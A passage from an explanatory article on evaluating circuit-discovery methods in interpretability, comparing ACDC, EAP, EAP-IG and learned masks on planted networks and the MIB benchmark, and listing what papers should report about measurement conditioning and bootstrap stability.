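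Training also swaps the outputs of components that have no assigned step, and penalizes the network if its answer changes. Without this penalty, unassigned components took over part of the computation. The collection has 86 networks with weights that look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

The known answer also has limits. When Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation, components outside the circuit also affected the output, perhaps because they supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Training determines which components matter but not exactly which connections between them do. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the listed connections could leave out contributions the circuit needs, so they kept every outgoing connection of each listed component. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues might be better for testing maps of direct connections,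 because their few connections can be read from the weights.

There may also be several right answers, so a test that lists only one circuit would count a valid alternative as a mistake. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores methods by how many of the minimal sufficient sets they find, using logic problems small enough to list every such set. Methods that judged each proposed set separately found at most a quarter of them.

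### How the search methods scored

Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 of their networks, whose circuits are known. ACDC, which tests edges by patching, did significantly better than EAP and about as well as EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep, although the two had looked about equal on hand-found circuits. Tests on known circuits can therefore reveal differences between methods that tests on hand-found circuits miss.

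The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues combines one planted network for the Mary and John task with four ordinary language models. For the planted network, the score is the AUC for telling real edges from absent ones. The ordinary models have no answer key, so the benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C recovers:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

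Here m is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the altered prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If f = 1, the circuit matches the model. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measures the area between the curve and the line f = 1, where a smaller area is better. The table shows some of the results.

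| Search method | Planted network, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, two names (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, two names (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
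| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Patching each edge scored best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples and that the edges' separate effects may not predict their combined effect. But noise alone would push the AUC towards 0.5, and reversing this ranking would have given 0.72. How the scores were ranked, or the answer key, may therefore be part of the problem.

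EAP with mean replacement shows the opposite pattern: it did much worse than EAP with altered prompts on GPT-2, but slightly better on the planted network. Its poor result on GPT-2 may be partly because the benchmark evaluates GPT-2 circuits with altered prompts, while the search used mean replacement.

The area score also depends little on how well small circuits perform. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with less than 2% of the edges (about 650 in GPT-2) and everything with more, the method would still score about 0.02, as good as the best result for that model.

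Later scores have improved slightly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another used bootstrapping to drop edges whose estimated effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Both reached 0.02 on GPT-2, compared with 0.03 for the best gradient methods in the table. But the second team's method scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.13. None of the new methods has a reported score on the planted network, so it is unclear whether they are better at finding real connections.

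### Do the results carry over?

Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic their planted networks are by training ordinary networks on the same tasks. They ran ACDC on both kinds, ablated the components it rejected, and measured accuracy at a range of thresholds. The planted networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than the compiled Tracr networks did. This makes the planted networks a better test than Tracr networks, but the method that does best on them may not be the best on language models.

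A method that fails on small planted networks may still work on large models, although Gupta and colleagues argue otherwise and call their benchmark a worst-case test. The planted networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they followed the circuit perfectly, and this may be why EAP did badly. A method can therefore fail on a planted network for a reason that does not apply to an ordinary one. Success on the benchmark does not guarantee success on large models either, since each planted network does only one task and has too few features for much superposition.

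### What to report

For maps inferred from driven responses, readers also need to know how well the experiments separate the candidate sources. Suppose A and B both change by 1 in the first experiment, while in the second A changes by 1 and B by 1.1. If only B feeds the target, with a strength of 1, the target changes by 1 in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second. But if the experimenter measures the second change as 1.05, an error of less than 5%, solving the equations gives both A and B a strength of 0.5, which halves the real connection and adds a false one.

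The condition number of the measurement matrix describes this sensitivity. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the matrix can stretch a set of connection strengths. It is about 42 here, and would be 1 if the experimenter changed A and B separately by equal amounts. With fewer experiments than candidates, the full matrix has no finite condition number. One can instead report its coherence, along with the condition number of the part of the matrix that covers the selected sources and the candidates that most resemble them.

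A paper that claims to have recovered a direct connection should report at least:

- the size and type of the perturbation, including the replacement value, any altered prompts, and whether the connection also appears with a smaller or larger change;
- the conditioning of the measurement matrix, and any sources that the experiments could not tell apart;
- the error in predicting interventions that were not used in fitting, compared with the error of a simple baseline and of random maps of the same size;
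- how often the connection appears across at least 100 bootstrap runs and under other reasonable settings, along with the size and accuracy of the resulting maps.
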